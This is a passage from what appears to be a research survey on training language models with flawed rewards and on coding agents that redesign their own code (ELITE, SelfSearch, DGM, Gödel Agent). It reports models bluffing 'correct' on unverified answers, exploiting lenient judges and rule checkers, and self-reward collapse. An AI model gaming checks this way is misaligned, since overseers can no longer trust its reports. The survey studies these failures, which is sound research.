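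Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that even the starting payoffs do not settle the outcome. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm the answer. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the reward pays a fixed amount b for every "correct" answer, including those about buggy programs. A successful bug report pays r, and the model succeeds with probability p. On a buggy program, bluffing therefore earns b for certain, while looking for the bug earns pr on average. In the simplest version of their theory, GRPO favours the honest answer when

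pr/b > 1

They tested this mainly on logic puzzles with the same structure. At pr/b = 0.95, just below the threshold, they compared a working checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but ignored the quality of the model's evidence. In all four runs with the checker, the share of honest answers fell at first and then recovered, ending at 68% to 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded better evidence, so p could rise enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffs replaced the honest answers.

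On harder puzzles at pr/b = 0.92, however, none of three runs with the checker recovered within 160 steps. Raising the reward for bug reports also has a drawback, because at pr/b = 3 two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the field's largest gap. Bottman and Oblomkov provide part of such a theory, for cases where one kind of answer is rewarded without being checked.

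### Evaluators whose errors nobody planted

Exploitable errors also occur in evaluators that researchers intended to be sound. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a language-model judge that returned only a pass or a fail. On the MATH problems, five of ten training runs collapsed, most of them within about 170 steps, and in those runs the model mostly stopped writing solutions. Ten runs are too few to narrow the collapse rate beyond roughly 20% to 80%. Chance early in training seems to decide whether the model discovers the error.

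*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that true performance levelled off instead when a rule-based checker supplied the reward. The model had to find a general rule that explains which trains in a set travel east. The checker tested only whether an answer labelled those trains correctly, so it also accepted answers that contained no general rule. A stricter checker, which renamed the trains before testing the rule, measured true performance. The two scores rose together until about step 250. The training score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the researchers trained a second copy of the model with the stricter checker, almost no gap appeared. The comparison covers one 7-billion-parameter model.

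Longer training may reveal errors that don't appear in a short run. Helff and colleagues found none of these false solutions in 1,000 answers from Olmo 3 32B, but 13 in 1,000 from Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning.

Weak unit tests did much less damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about a hundred per problem, with five 400-step runs for each. With the original tests, training scores were 8.37 points higher, but performance on other problems was only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the drop. Among programs that earned a reward from the original tests, the share that failed the larger set rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. In Zhang's audit, about half of the failing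 programs had real bugs, and most of the others failed because of problems with the larger test set.

The model probably could not learn a general habit from these errors, because a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is useless on the next. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the model did not learn them during training. When right and wrong programs in a group both passed, they received the same reward, so the update did not favour the wrong ones.

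Training with either set of tests improved performance on other problems by only about two points, so there was little improvement to lose. The upper bound of 0.75 points is about a third of that improvement. Zhang replicated the main measurements in two other model families, again using small models and short runs.

Errors tied to particular questions can do more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as reference answers, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The damage was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse under the binary judge.

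### Why measured accuracy goes out of date

An evaluator's error rates are averages over the answers a model currently writes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and only the wrong answers that have a certain feature. If 2% of wrong answers have the feature, FP is 0.02 and J is 0.98. If training raises that share to 90%, J falls to 0.10, even though the checker hasn't changed.

Gupta and Joshi describe such a shift in training with a weak judge, which marked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that the shift also occurs with checkers that have reference answers. Zhang's unit tests are a counterexample, since the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed nearly constant.

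A judge's accuracy before training still roughly predicts whether it will improve the model. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, and judges with 92% or more improved it. But a checker that was far more accurate than a standard one on fixed answers added only 0.8 points when it supplied the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward.

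### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

Some loops have no outside evaluator and reward the model for agreeing with itself. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it scores 1. Other methods reward the model for assigning a high probability to its own words. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, normally relies on known answers or tests.

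Let p be the share of the model's answers that match the majority, and let β be the strength of a KL penalty that holds the model close to its current state. If one round of training ran to completion, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way each time. The formula is the same whether or not the majority answer is right. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time. They derive similar results for confidence rewards and call the process sharpening.

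Majority voting can look more accurate than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a question, and only two of them agree. Those two match the majority label and are rewarded, while the other six correctly receive 0, so 75% of the rewards are right. But training still makes the rewarded wrong answer more likely.

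### Early gains and later collapse

These methods often work well at first. Gupta and Joshi report that majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the problems may have been in the model's pretraining data. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 problems, majority voting initially matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition benchmarks.

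The majority-vote reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. varied the main training settings for five kinds of self-reward, and nearly every setting led to a decline. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

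How the model failed depended on the reward. Rewards that multiplied the probabilities of all the words favoured very short answers, while rewards that averaged the model's certainty over the words favoured repetitive text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting. Freezing the evaluator does not reliably help. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model learned to exploit a frozen confidence scorer by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the model held up for all 150 steps. But in longer runs elsewhere, confidence rewards that changed with the model also led to collapse.

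He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems prevented collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour locally, whereas a large one changes it more generally. They therefore consider self-rewards safer for adapting a model to a small group of questions than for large-scale training. The model's starting knowledge also matters, because sharpening helps only where confident answers tend to be right. Models that took longer to collapse under self-rewards also gained more from training with true rewards.

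### How much outside checking is enough

True answers for some of the problems can prevent collapse, but it matters which problems get them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labeling 20% of the problems was enough when the researchers selected them deliberately, but not when they picked them at random. In another, a proof checker tested the majority answer before the model received a reward, and the model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with true rewards.

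Even an inaccurate outside check can help. In Gupta and Joshi's tests of a tool-based checker, only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Weighting votes toward accepted answers still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding rejected answers made results worse, presumably because many of them were correct.

Egashira and colleagues alternated the checker containing their planted errors with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With an error that caused collapse, this only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the models learned only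 from the perfect one.

### Does self-reward teach anything new?

If self-reward only sharpens a model, it can make good answers more frequent but cannot add new abilities. Large gains in first-attempt accuracy do not rule this out, because sharpening alone can produce them. In the study by Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the arithmetic problems before any training. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, raised this to 53.3%, still without training.

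He et al. tested for sharpening by training Qwen3-1.7B separately on each of 25 mathematics problems with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its answer without changing whether the answer was right. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

A follow-up experiment by He and colleagues provides only weak evidence against the claim. They trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which its most confident answers were mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right, but these were the same two that had improved in the first experiment, and the model's most confident answers to them were usually right already. Training on one problem can therefore sharpen the model's answers to others without necessarily giving it a new ability. The proof does not cover this effect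 because it treats each question separately.

Larger samples favour the sharpening account. Gupta and Joshi pooled results from three models trained with majority voting and report that the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Training with an outside reward can look similar. Before training, at the lower temperature, Qwen3-1.7B solved 93.8% of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training with a perfect checker, it solved 91.0%. But OLMo3-7B rose from 81.0% to 96.2% on the same measure. Training with a perfect checker therefore sometimes lets a model solve problems that it previously could not solve in 16 attempts, although it might have solved some of them with more attempts.

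### Remedies and the errors they were tested on

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Nobody has tested the corrections for random errors on errors that a model can exploit. Helff and colleagues' stricter checker closes a loophole specific to its logic task. Retraining the binary judge on its known mistakes prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets, but a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

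Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each used only one task or a few models. No remedy has yet been shown to work against random errors, systematic errors that the model cannot exploit, and exploitable errors together.

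## Agents that redesign themselves without task scores

A design loop that uses no task scores cannot learn to exploit them, but it also has no direct way to detect when an edit makes the agent worse. Two coding-agent loops from 2026, ELITE and SelfSearch, still improved their agents without scores. This is more surprising if self-edits often go wrong even in loops with working scores.

### Failed edits in loops with working scores

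*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent almost complete freedom to change itself. The agent reads its own code from the computer's memory and replaces parts of it while the program is running, including the code that decides what to change next. It can test its current version on a validation set, but testing is optional, and an edit takes effect whether or not a test supports it. Because an error could end the run, Yin and colleagues added a rule that the agent abandons its current sequence of actions after an error and passes the error message to the next round. With GPT-3.5, the resulting agent solved 64.2% of the problems in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 28.0% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The final score does not measure how many edits failed along the way.

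DGM's validity gate gives a count of broken agents. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the figures for the full loop and two reduced versions. Editing ability refers to the SWE-bench run, and the Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version of DGM | Agents that could still edit code | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
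| Full loop | 51.3% | 50% | 38% |
| No archive | 32.5% | 23% | 14% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 32.5% | 39% | 28% |

These percentages correspond to 41 and 26 working agents out of 80 new agents per run. Even in the full loop, about half of the edits destroyed a basic ability. If a loop accepted every such edit unchecked, the agent would have about a 1 in 800 chance of still being able to edit code after ten rounds, by the earlier survival calculation. The difference between 41 and 26 is less certain than it looks, because agents in the same run inherit code from each other, and one fragile ancestor can have many broken descendants.

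The version without an archive is the closest of the three to a loop without scores. It always edits the latest agent that can still edit code, so scores don't affect which agent it chooses, although the agent still reads logs of its own benchmark runs. Its best agent gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the loop keeps only the latest agent, one poor edit makes later improvements harder. Checking only that the agent could still edit code was therefore not enough for this loop to improve much with the 2024 model it used.

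Good ideas can also fail in the implementation. Li, Li and Li point to two DGM agents that both set out to add more precise editing tools. One scored 23.3% on SWE-bench and the other 40.5%.

### Do earlier designs help later ones?

Without scores, a loop might still learn from its earlier designs. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) compared ADAS, whose meta agent receives every earlier design and its score, with two alternatives. They ran each version three times. The table shows the results on new questions.

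| Designs shown to the meta agent | MGSM | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All designs so far | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| Only the seven supplied at the start | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| The seven with the highest scores | 53.5% | 55.2% |

The best of the supplied designs scored 38.4% on MGSM and averaged 49.0%. The meta agent did worse when it was shown all of its own previous designs than when it was shown none. Showing it only the best ones worked about as well as showing it none, so using scores to guide new proposals helped little in this experiment.

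Scores mattered more for the final choice, so a loop without them needs another way to avoid the weaker designs. In every version, the loop submitted the design with the highest score on its training questions. When the meta agent saw only the supplied designs, the best design solved 56.2% of the MGSM training questions, while the top fifteen averaged 39.8%. Part of this gap comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, but the chosen design still solved 51.8% of the new questions.

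### How ELITE works

Ren and colleagues built ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate) to combine several edits instead of picking only the best one. No candidate attempts a benchmark task during the search. The loop runs for ten generations, each with five steps.

1. A language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits. It writes seven proposals, each of which names a limitation in the code and a way to fix it.
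2. A coding agent implements each proposal in a separate copy of the same parent, with a limit of 30 minutes per copy.
3. A validity gate checks that each edit changes something, that the code compiles, that the tools load, and that the edit stays within the permitted files. The loop drops the copies that fail.
4. The coding agent reads summaries of the remaining edits, picks one to three that seem compatible, and reads their code in full. It then writes a new version of the parent that combines the useful parts.
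5. A stricter gate runs the new version through scripted scenarios. These test whether tool calls and replies match up, whether messages come in the right order, and whether the agent stops within a set limit. If the new version fails, the loop keeps the parent.

One generation shows why combining edits can work better than choosing between them. The parent's tool for running shell commands did not report whether a command failed, and it froze when a command produced a lot of output. One copy reported failures but still froze, while another could return 100,000 lines of output but did not report failures. The version that combined their edits fixed both problems.

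Combining edits can also remove faults. In another generation, one copy gained a tool that replaced the closest match when it could not find the exact text. When asked to change `timeout_s`, which did not exist, the tool changed `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version accepted an inexact match only if the difference was in trailing spaces. Both faults were visible in the code, so no benchmark was needed to find them.

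### ELITE's results

Ren and colleagues ran each version below three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting from the same agent each time. DGM and HGM guided their searches using results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The other two benchmarks tested whether the improvements carried over to tasks that no loop had used.

| Loop | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
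|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without gates | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

ELITE's gain of 25.6 points on Pro is too large to be sampling error. It finished one or two tasks out of 60 behind DGM and HGM, but the winner's curse probably inflates their final Pro scores, which come from the same tasks that guided their searches. ELITE had no access to results on those tasks during its search.

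On Verified and Polyglot, every ELITE run beat every DGM and HGM run, so luck in individual runs probably does not explain ELITE's lead. The choice of tasks is a larger source of doubt. A score of about 70% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and repeating the search on the same tasks does not reduce that error. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed by 2.7 to 4.4 points on Pro and led by at least 2.7 points on the other benchmarks, but DGM and HGM had only one run each.

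DGM transferred better in the original experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the agent it developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That starting agent was much weaker, so it had more room for general improvements.

ELITE's starting agent was also simple. It could only replace whole files, and it could see only the first 10,000 characters of a file. To see whether ELITE could improve a more established design, Ren and colleagues ran it once on mini-swe-agent, a widely available coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score on Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. The scores on Verified and Polyglot rose by 8 and 6 points, but these gains represent only four and three tasks.

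Skipping the benchmark tests saves time and money. With DeepSeek, an ELITE run took about 5 hours and cost $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for DGM and 16 hours and $30 for HGM. The saving matters because automated design often doesn't recover its cost. El and colleagues found that on two of their four benchmarks, a designed agent's cost per correct answer fell below that of a supplied design only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did.

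### What the gates prevent

Without its gates, ELITE ended about where it started on Pro, 12.7 points below its starting score on Verified and 18.7 points below it on Polyglot. These are averages of three runs, and the individual runs could have differed widely. If one run had produced an agent that solved nothing and the other two had matched the full version of ELITE, the averages would be 57.1%, 48.9% and 46.2%, close to the reported 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%. This would also explain why the average fell least on Pro, where successful runs gain the most.

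Alternatively, all three runs may have become somewhat worse. Ren and colleagues give only the averages, so the experiment shows that the gates matter but not whether they prevent an occasional collapse or a general decline. Someone who relies on a single run would face a one in three chance of losing the agent in the first case, and a near certainty of a weaker agent in the second.

In one DeepSeek run, the first gate rejected 7 of 48 edits. Six of these rejections were false alarms from an overcautious type check, and the seventh edit had changed a file it was not allowed to change. The second, stricter gate rejected two of seven combined agents, one because it handled its tool calls in the wrong order and the other because it exceeded its call limit. The second gate therefore made two of the three valid rejections in this run.

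The rule for handling failures also mattered, because five of the ten generations failed. In three, the model did not produce a usable set of proposals, and in two, the second gate rejected the result. Each time, the loop kept its current agent, so the agent got neither better nor worse.

### What the gates let through

After the same DeepSeek run finished, Ren and colleagues tested all seven edited copies from its first successful generation on the 60 Pro tasks. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. The seventh solved two tasks (3.3%). The first gate probably let it through, since none of the recorded rejections was for an agent that had stopped working properly.

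The combined agent scored 81.7%, so the faulty edit did not ruin it. A loop that picked one of the seven copies at random would have had a one in seven chance of near-total failure. In a further check on ten tasks, the combined agents from the five successful generations averaged 68.0%, while the valid copies they drew on averaged 48.0%. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that combining edits filters out some bad ones.

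The six good copies also help explain why the loop works without scores. Each raised the starting agent's score by 17 to 23 points, so in the terms of the earlier theory, the average effect of a working edit was strongly positive. This may hold only while the agent has obvious faults. The next four accepted versions added a net 5.0 points, and two of them lowered the score. That net gain is three tasks out of 60, or about one standard error, so the later edits may not have improved the agent at all. On mini-swe-agent, however, most of the improvement came after the first accepted edit.

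Ren and colleagues also changed how the loop produces the next agent but kept the gates. The first row in the table below is the average of three runs, and each of the other rows is a single run.

| How the loop produces the next agent | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines parts of seven edits | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Tests all seven and keeps the best | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
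| Has a model choose one of the seven | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Has a model compare the seven in pairs | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Makes one edit and keeps it if valid | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The version that tested every copy on 30 Pro tasks reached the highest Pro score, using 210 tests per generation. Its agent scored lower than the full version of ELITE on the other benchmarks and solved one fewer task than the starting agent on Polyglot. This suggests that selection fitted the agent to Pro, but the gap with full ELITE on Verified is less than two tasks, and one run is not enough to distinguish overfitting from chance.

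The simplest loop without scores makes one edit at a time and keeps each edit that is valid. It gained 21.7 points on Pro but nothing elsewhere. DGM without an archive gained only 3 points on SWE-bench under a similar rule. The newer model probably makes better edits, though the two experiments also used different tasks and instructions.

The version with pairwise comparisons, a simple case of a loop gated by a language-model judge, lost 18 points on Polyglot but improved on the other benchmarks. Its final agent had passed the gates, so a valid agent can still perform well below the starting point on some kinds of task.

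### How SelfSearch works

ELITE looks for faults by reading the agent's code. In *SelfSearch*, the agent instead looks for difficulties it had while editing itself. It can change its instructions, tools and control code, but not the program that calls the language model, enforces limits and keeps records, so it cannot break that program or rewrite its own history.

SelfSearch develops two lines of agents in parallel. It instructs agents in the "capability" line to create new tools that address a limitation, and agents in the "adaptive" line to find better ways of changing their approach when a plan fails. Before the first generation, the starting agent edits itself once under each instruction. The loop throws away the edited code but keeps the records of what happened.

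In each of the next ten generations, the current agent in each line receives an editable copy of itself and the records of both lines' previous edits. A record contains the agent's reasoning, every tool call and its result, and the changes to the code. The agent uses these records to look for a weakness, edits the copy to fix it, and runs checks it chooses itself. The edited copy then makes the next generation's edit. A final check confirms that the copy still has the required interface. No score influences the search, and the last agent in each line is the result.

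The records led to fixes that built on each other. In generation 5 of the DeepSeek search, the adaptive line shortened long search results by cutting out the middle of each line of text, which could remove the text that matched. In generation 6, the capability line found this fault in the record and centred each excerpt on the match. In generation 7, the adaptive line reproduced the fault, copied the repair and confirmed that it worked.

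The GPT agents spent several generations refining one such tool, a program for reading edit records, but never used it on benchmark tasks. The most widely used new tool replaces an exact piece of text instead of a whole file. It appeared within the first two generations, and the final agents used it on 71% to 79% of tasks.

### Which gains exceed the sampling error

*SelfSearch* ran one search with GPT-5.6 models and one with DeepSeek V4 models. In each, a larger model made the edits and a smaller one did the benchmark tasks. The last column pools the three benchmarks, counting each task equally.

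| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | All 269 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, start | 75.0% | 53.3% | 43.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT, capability | 77.5% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 66.2% |
| GPT, adaptive | 75.0% | 58.3% | 44.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek, start | 81.7% | 68.3% | 65.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek, capability | 86.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
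| DeepSeek, adaptive | 86.7% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 78.8% |

Ten of the twelve benchmark scores for the new agents are higher than at the start, one is the same and one is lower. Most of the individual gains are small compared with the error from testing on a limited number of tasks. If an agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score on N tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error is 4.0 points with p = 0.75 and 120 tasks, and 6.4 points with p = 0.53 and 60 tasks. If two agents attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.4 times as large, or 5.6 and 9.1 points. None of the gains on Verified or Multilingual exceeds these values.

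The comparison is a little more precise than that because the old and new agents attempted the same tasks. Only tasks that one agent solved and the other failed affect the difference, and the standard error of the difference, in tasks, is roughly the square root of the number of such tasks. That number can be worked out from the paper's cost comparison, which includes how many tasks both agents solved. On Terminal-Bench, the GPT capability agent solved 16 tasks that the starting agent had failed and failed six that the starting agent had solved, a net gain of ten tasks with a standard error of 4.7. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time, so one such result among twelve comparisons is weak evidence.

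Pooling the benchmarks gives a clearer answer.

| Agent | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, capability | 28 | 11 | 17 | 6.2 |
| GPT, adaptive | 18 | 14 | 4 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek, capability | 25 | 13 | 12 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 26 | 11 | 15 | 6.1 |

The GPT capability agent and the DeepSeek adaptive agent improved by at least about two and a half standard errors. The DeepSeek capability agent's improvement was borderline, and the GPT adaptive agent may not have improved at all. SelfSearch can therefore probably improve an agent, by perhaps five points across these benchmarks. Each model had only one search, and the two lines in a search shared their records, so it is unknown how reliably SelfSearch produces improvements.

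The DeepSeek agents also became 16.5% to 52.9% cheaper to run on tasks that both the old and new agents solved. The GPT agents' costs fell less and, in one case, rose slightly.

The ablations are too small to show which parts of SelfSearch matter. Withholding the records lowered the average score on Verified by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. Having the starting agent make every edit lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points. All four drops were expected, but each is smaller than the standard error of a single score. In a similar ablation of DGM, having the starting agent make every edit lowered the score on SWE-bench much more, from 50% to 39%.

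*SelfSearch* also compares its loop with two searches that used scores. On the 110 Verified tasks not used in those searches, the DeepSeek agents solved 87.3%, compared with 81.8% and 86.4% for the score-guided agents. On Multilingual, they solved 66.7% and 73.3%, compared with 73.3% and 70.0%. These differences do not establish that either approach is better. The comparison is also weak evidence about searches with reliable scores, because both searches tested each candidate on only ten tasks. At a success rate of 80%, a ten-task score has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points, so luck largely determined which agents were selected.

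### What remains without scores

A loop without task scores still has other information. The table compares what DGM, ELITE and SelfSearch use during a search.

| Information | DGM | ELITE | SelfSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benchmark tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Errors from running code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check before keeping an agent | Compiles and can edit code | Two validity gates | Has the required interface |
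| Record of past activity | Logs of benchmark attempts | Short history of edits | Full records of the latest edits |

All three also rely on what the language model already knows, which may be their most important resource. DGM, ELITE and SelfSearch started from similar agents that could only replace whole files, and each added a tool for replacing an exact piece of text. *SelfSearch* notes that several of its agents' tools resemble ones that researchers had already designed for coding agents. The model may have learned in training that such tools help, so it would not have needed a score to find out. The gains from random rewards in weight training similarly came from what the model already knew.

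Errors and local checks provide information specific to the agent being redesigned. A failed command shows that something is wrong, and a small test can confirm a repair. This feedback is unusually relevant for a coding agent, because editing its own code uses much the same skills as the benchmark tasks. An agent that gives medical advice could edit its code without errors and still give worse advice. ELITE and SelfSearch have been tested only on computer-based technical tasks, so the approach may not carry over to work where success is harder for the agent to check for itself.

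People also supply information. In SelfSearch, researchers refined the goals and design guidance by reading the records and code from pilot searches, without running benchmarks, and wrote different guidance for the two models. Their judgement about which edits looked useful therefore shaped the search before it began.

"Without task scores" describes the *SelfSearch* and ELITE loops more accurately than "reward-free" or "evaluation-free". *SelfSearch* uses "reward-free" to mean that no benchmark result guides the edits or the choice of agents, and its method fits that narrow definition. But the agent still receives feedback on whether its actions succeed, and it is instructed to use that feedback when deciding which changes to keep. "Evaluation-free", from the title of the ELITE paper, is less accurate. ELITE's gates return a pass or a fail, and the model that combines the edits must judge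 their quality by looking for the ones with "the strongest behavioral mechanisms".

ELITE and SelfSearch were designed to work without task scores, so they have other ways to decide what to keep. A loop built around scores may have no such substitute when its evaluator fails and starts returning a constant. DGM would still have its validity gate and task logs, but the version of DGM without an archive had both and barely improved.

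## Agents that redesign themselves under a noisy, biased or outdated evaluator

ELITE and SelfSearch work without task scores, but most design loops depend on them, and those scores can be noisy, biased or out of date. In most experiments so far, a flawed evaluator has left the agent close to its starting performance rather than making it much worse. How much performance is lost depends on how often the scores are wrong and how the loop uses them.

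### Noise that remains when the reward is correct

A self-improving loop's results can vary widely between runs even when its reward is accurate. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* tests two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and consults them during later ones. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into reusable procedures. ReasoningBank also draws lessons from failures, and retrieves only the notes that seem relevant to the current task. Agents using GPT-5-mini worked through three web-browsing benchmarks. The researchers told the note-writing model whether each attempt had really succeeded, because they had found a language-model judge too noisy. They ran each method three times and compared it with an agent that kept no notes.

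Results varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, each covering one memory method on one group of tasks. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. However, three runs give only a rough measure of variation. The standard deviation rose by more than half in 11 of the 24 comparisons, but about seven would be expected to show such a rise even if memory made no difference. The evidence is stronger for ReasoningBank, where variation increased in 10 of 12 groups of tasks, than for Agent Workflow Memory, where it increased in seven of 12.

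Performance also depended on the order of the tasks. In WebArena's standard order, which begins with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When the tasks were shuffled, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Real users do not send requests in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably closer to ordinary use.

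A correct reward did not prevent this loss because it scored the attempt, and nothing tested the note the agent saved. In map tasks, for instance, the website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over a sphere's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier it saved it, the more often it retrieved the formula in later tasks. Other notes included advice to use programming interfaces that the agent could not use, or to ask a nonexistent user for confirmation, which could leave the agent waiting until time ran out. Bugs in the benchmark's checks also caused some correct answers to count as failures, and the agent then wrote lessons about mistakes it had not made.

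Giving the note-writing model the scoring criteria, the browser's error messages and a warning about unsuitable strategies solved only part of the problem. In one shuffled order, this raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% of the agent without memory. Testing whether each note helps on later tasks might have prevented more of the loss, but neither method includes such a test.

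### How much of a climb can a gate produce?

The legal-agent loop in *Parthenon Law* tests each change before keeping it, but the test is noisy. In one experiment, the loop spent ten steps improving an agent on ten difficult legal tasks, graded on 545 criteria in total. At each step the agent attempted all ten tasks, and a model then proposed edits to its tools, instructions and reference material. The loop kept an edited version only if it beat the best score so far. Raw scores varied by several points between steps, but with GPT-5.4-mini the best score so far rose from 45.3% to 55.8%.

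A best-so-far score can rise from noise alone, so the gate may account for part of this climb. If ten equally good versions are each scored with normally distributed error, the best score exceeds the first by 1.54 standard deviations on average. If the criteria were independent and the agent passed each one half the time, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points, and the gate would add 3.3 points. The real error is probably larger, because criteria for the same task tend to fail together. A standard deviation of 4 points would fit the swings between steps, and the gate would then account for 6.2 of the 10.5 points. Some of the swings may reflect real differences between versions, which would lower this estimate.

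The gate would inflate the score more if it worked on each task separately. The paper plots a best-so-far line for every task, and if the overall score combines these lines, it includes the luckiest attempt at each task. One task has about 55 criteria, so under the same assumptions its score would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. Noise alone would then produce an average rise of 10.4 points, almost the entire climb. The edits may still have helped, but the climb is not good evidence that they did.

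*Parthenon Law* emphasises that a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ended within 0.4 points of the first, but two final scores on the same ten tasks could easily agree by chance. A separate experiment on all 1,251 tasks in the benchmark is more convincing. GPT-5.4-mini met 82.0% of the criteria with the complete Parthenon system and 68.2% without it, a difference too large for lucky selection to explain. However, the complete system contains a separate skill file for each of those tasks, so the result does not show how well the approach would work on new ones.

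### How a lenient judge stops an agent from discarding bad skills

Some judges err mostly in one direction. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, studied judges that pass failed work. They used a loop called Ratchet, in which an agent keeps a library of skills, or short written instructions for particular kinds of task. A model writes new skills from recurring failures, and the agent uses at most one skill per task. A program called the curator keeps a tally for each skill:

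contribution = (passes − failures) / trials

The curator retires a skill if its contribution is −0.1 or lower after at least 24 trials, meaning it passed at most 45% of its trials. The library can hold only 12 active skills, so the loop also evicts some when the library is full.

Let a be the share of a skill's trials that truly succeed. With the error rates FP and FN from the theory section, the share that appears to pass is

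(1 − FN)a + FP(1 − a) = FP + J·a

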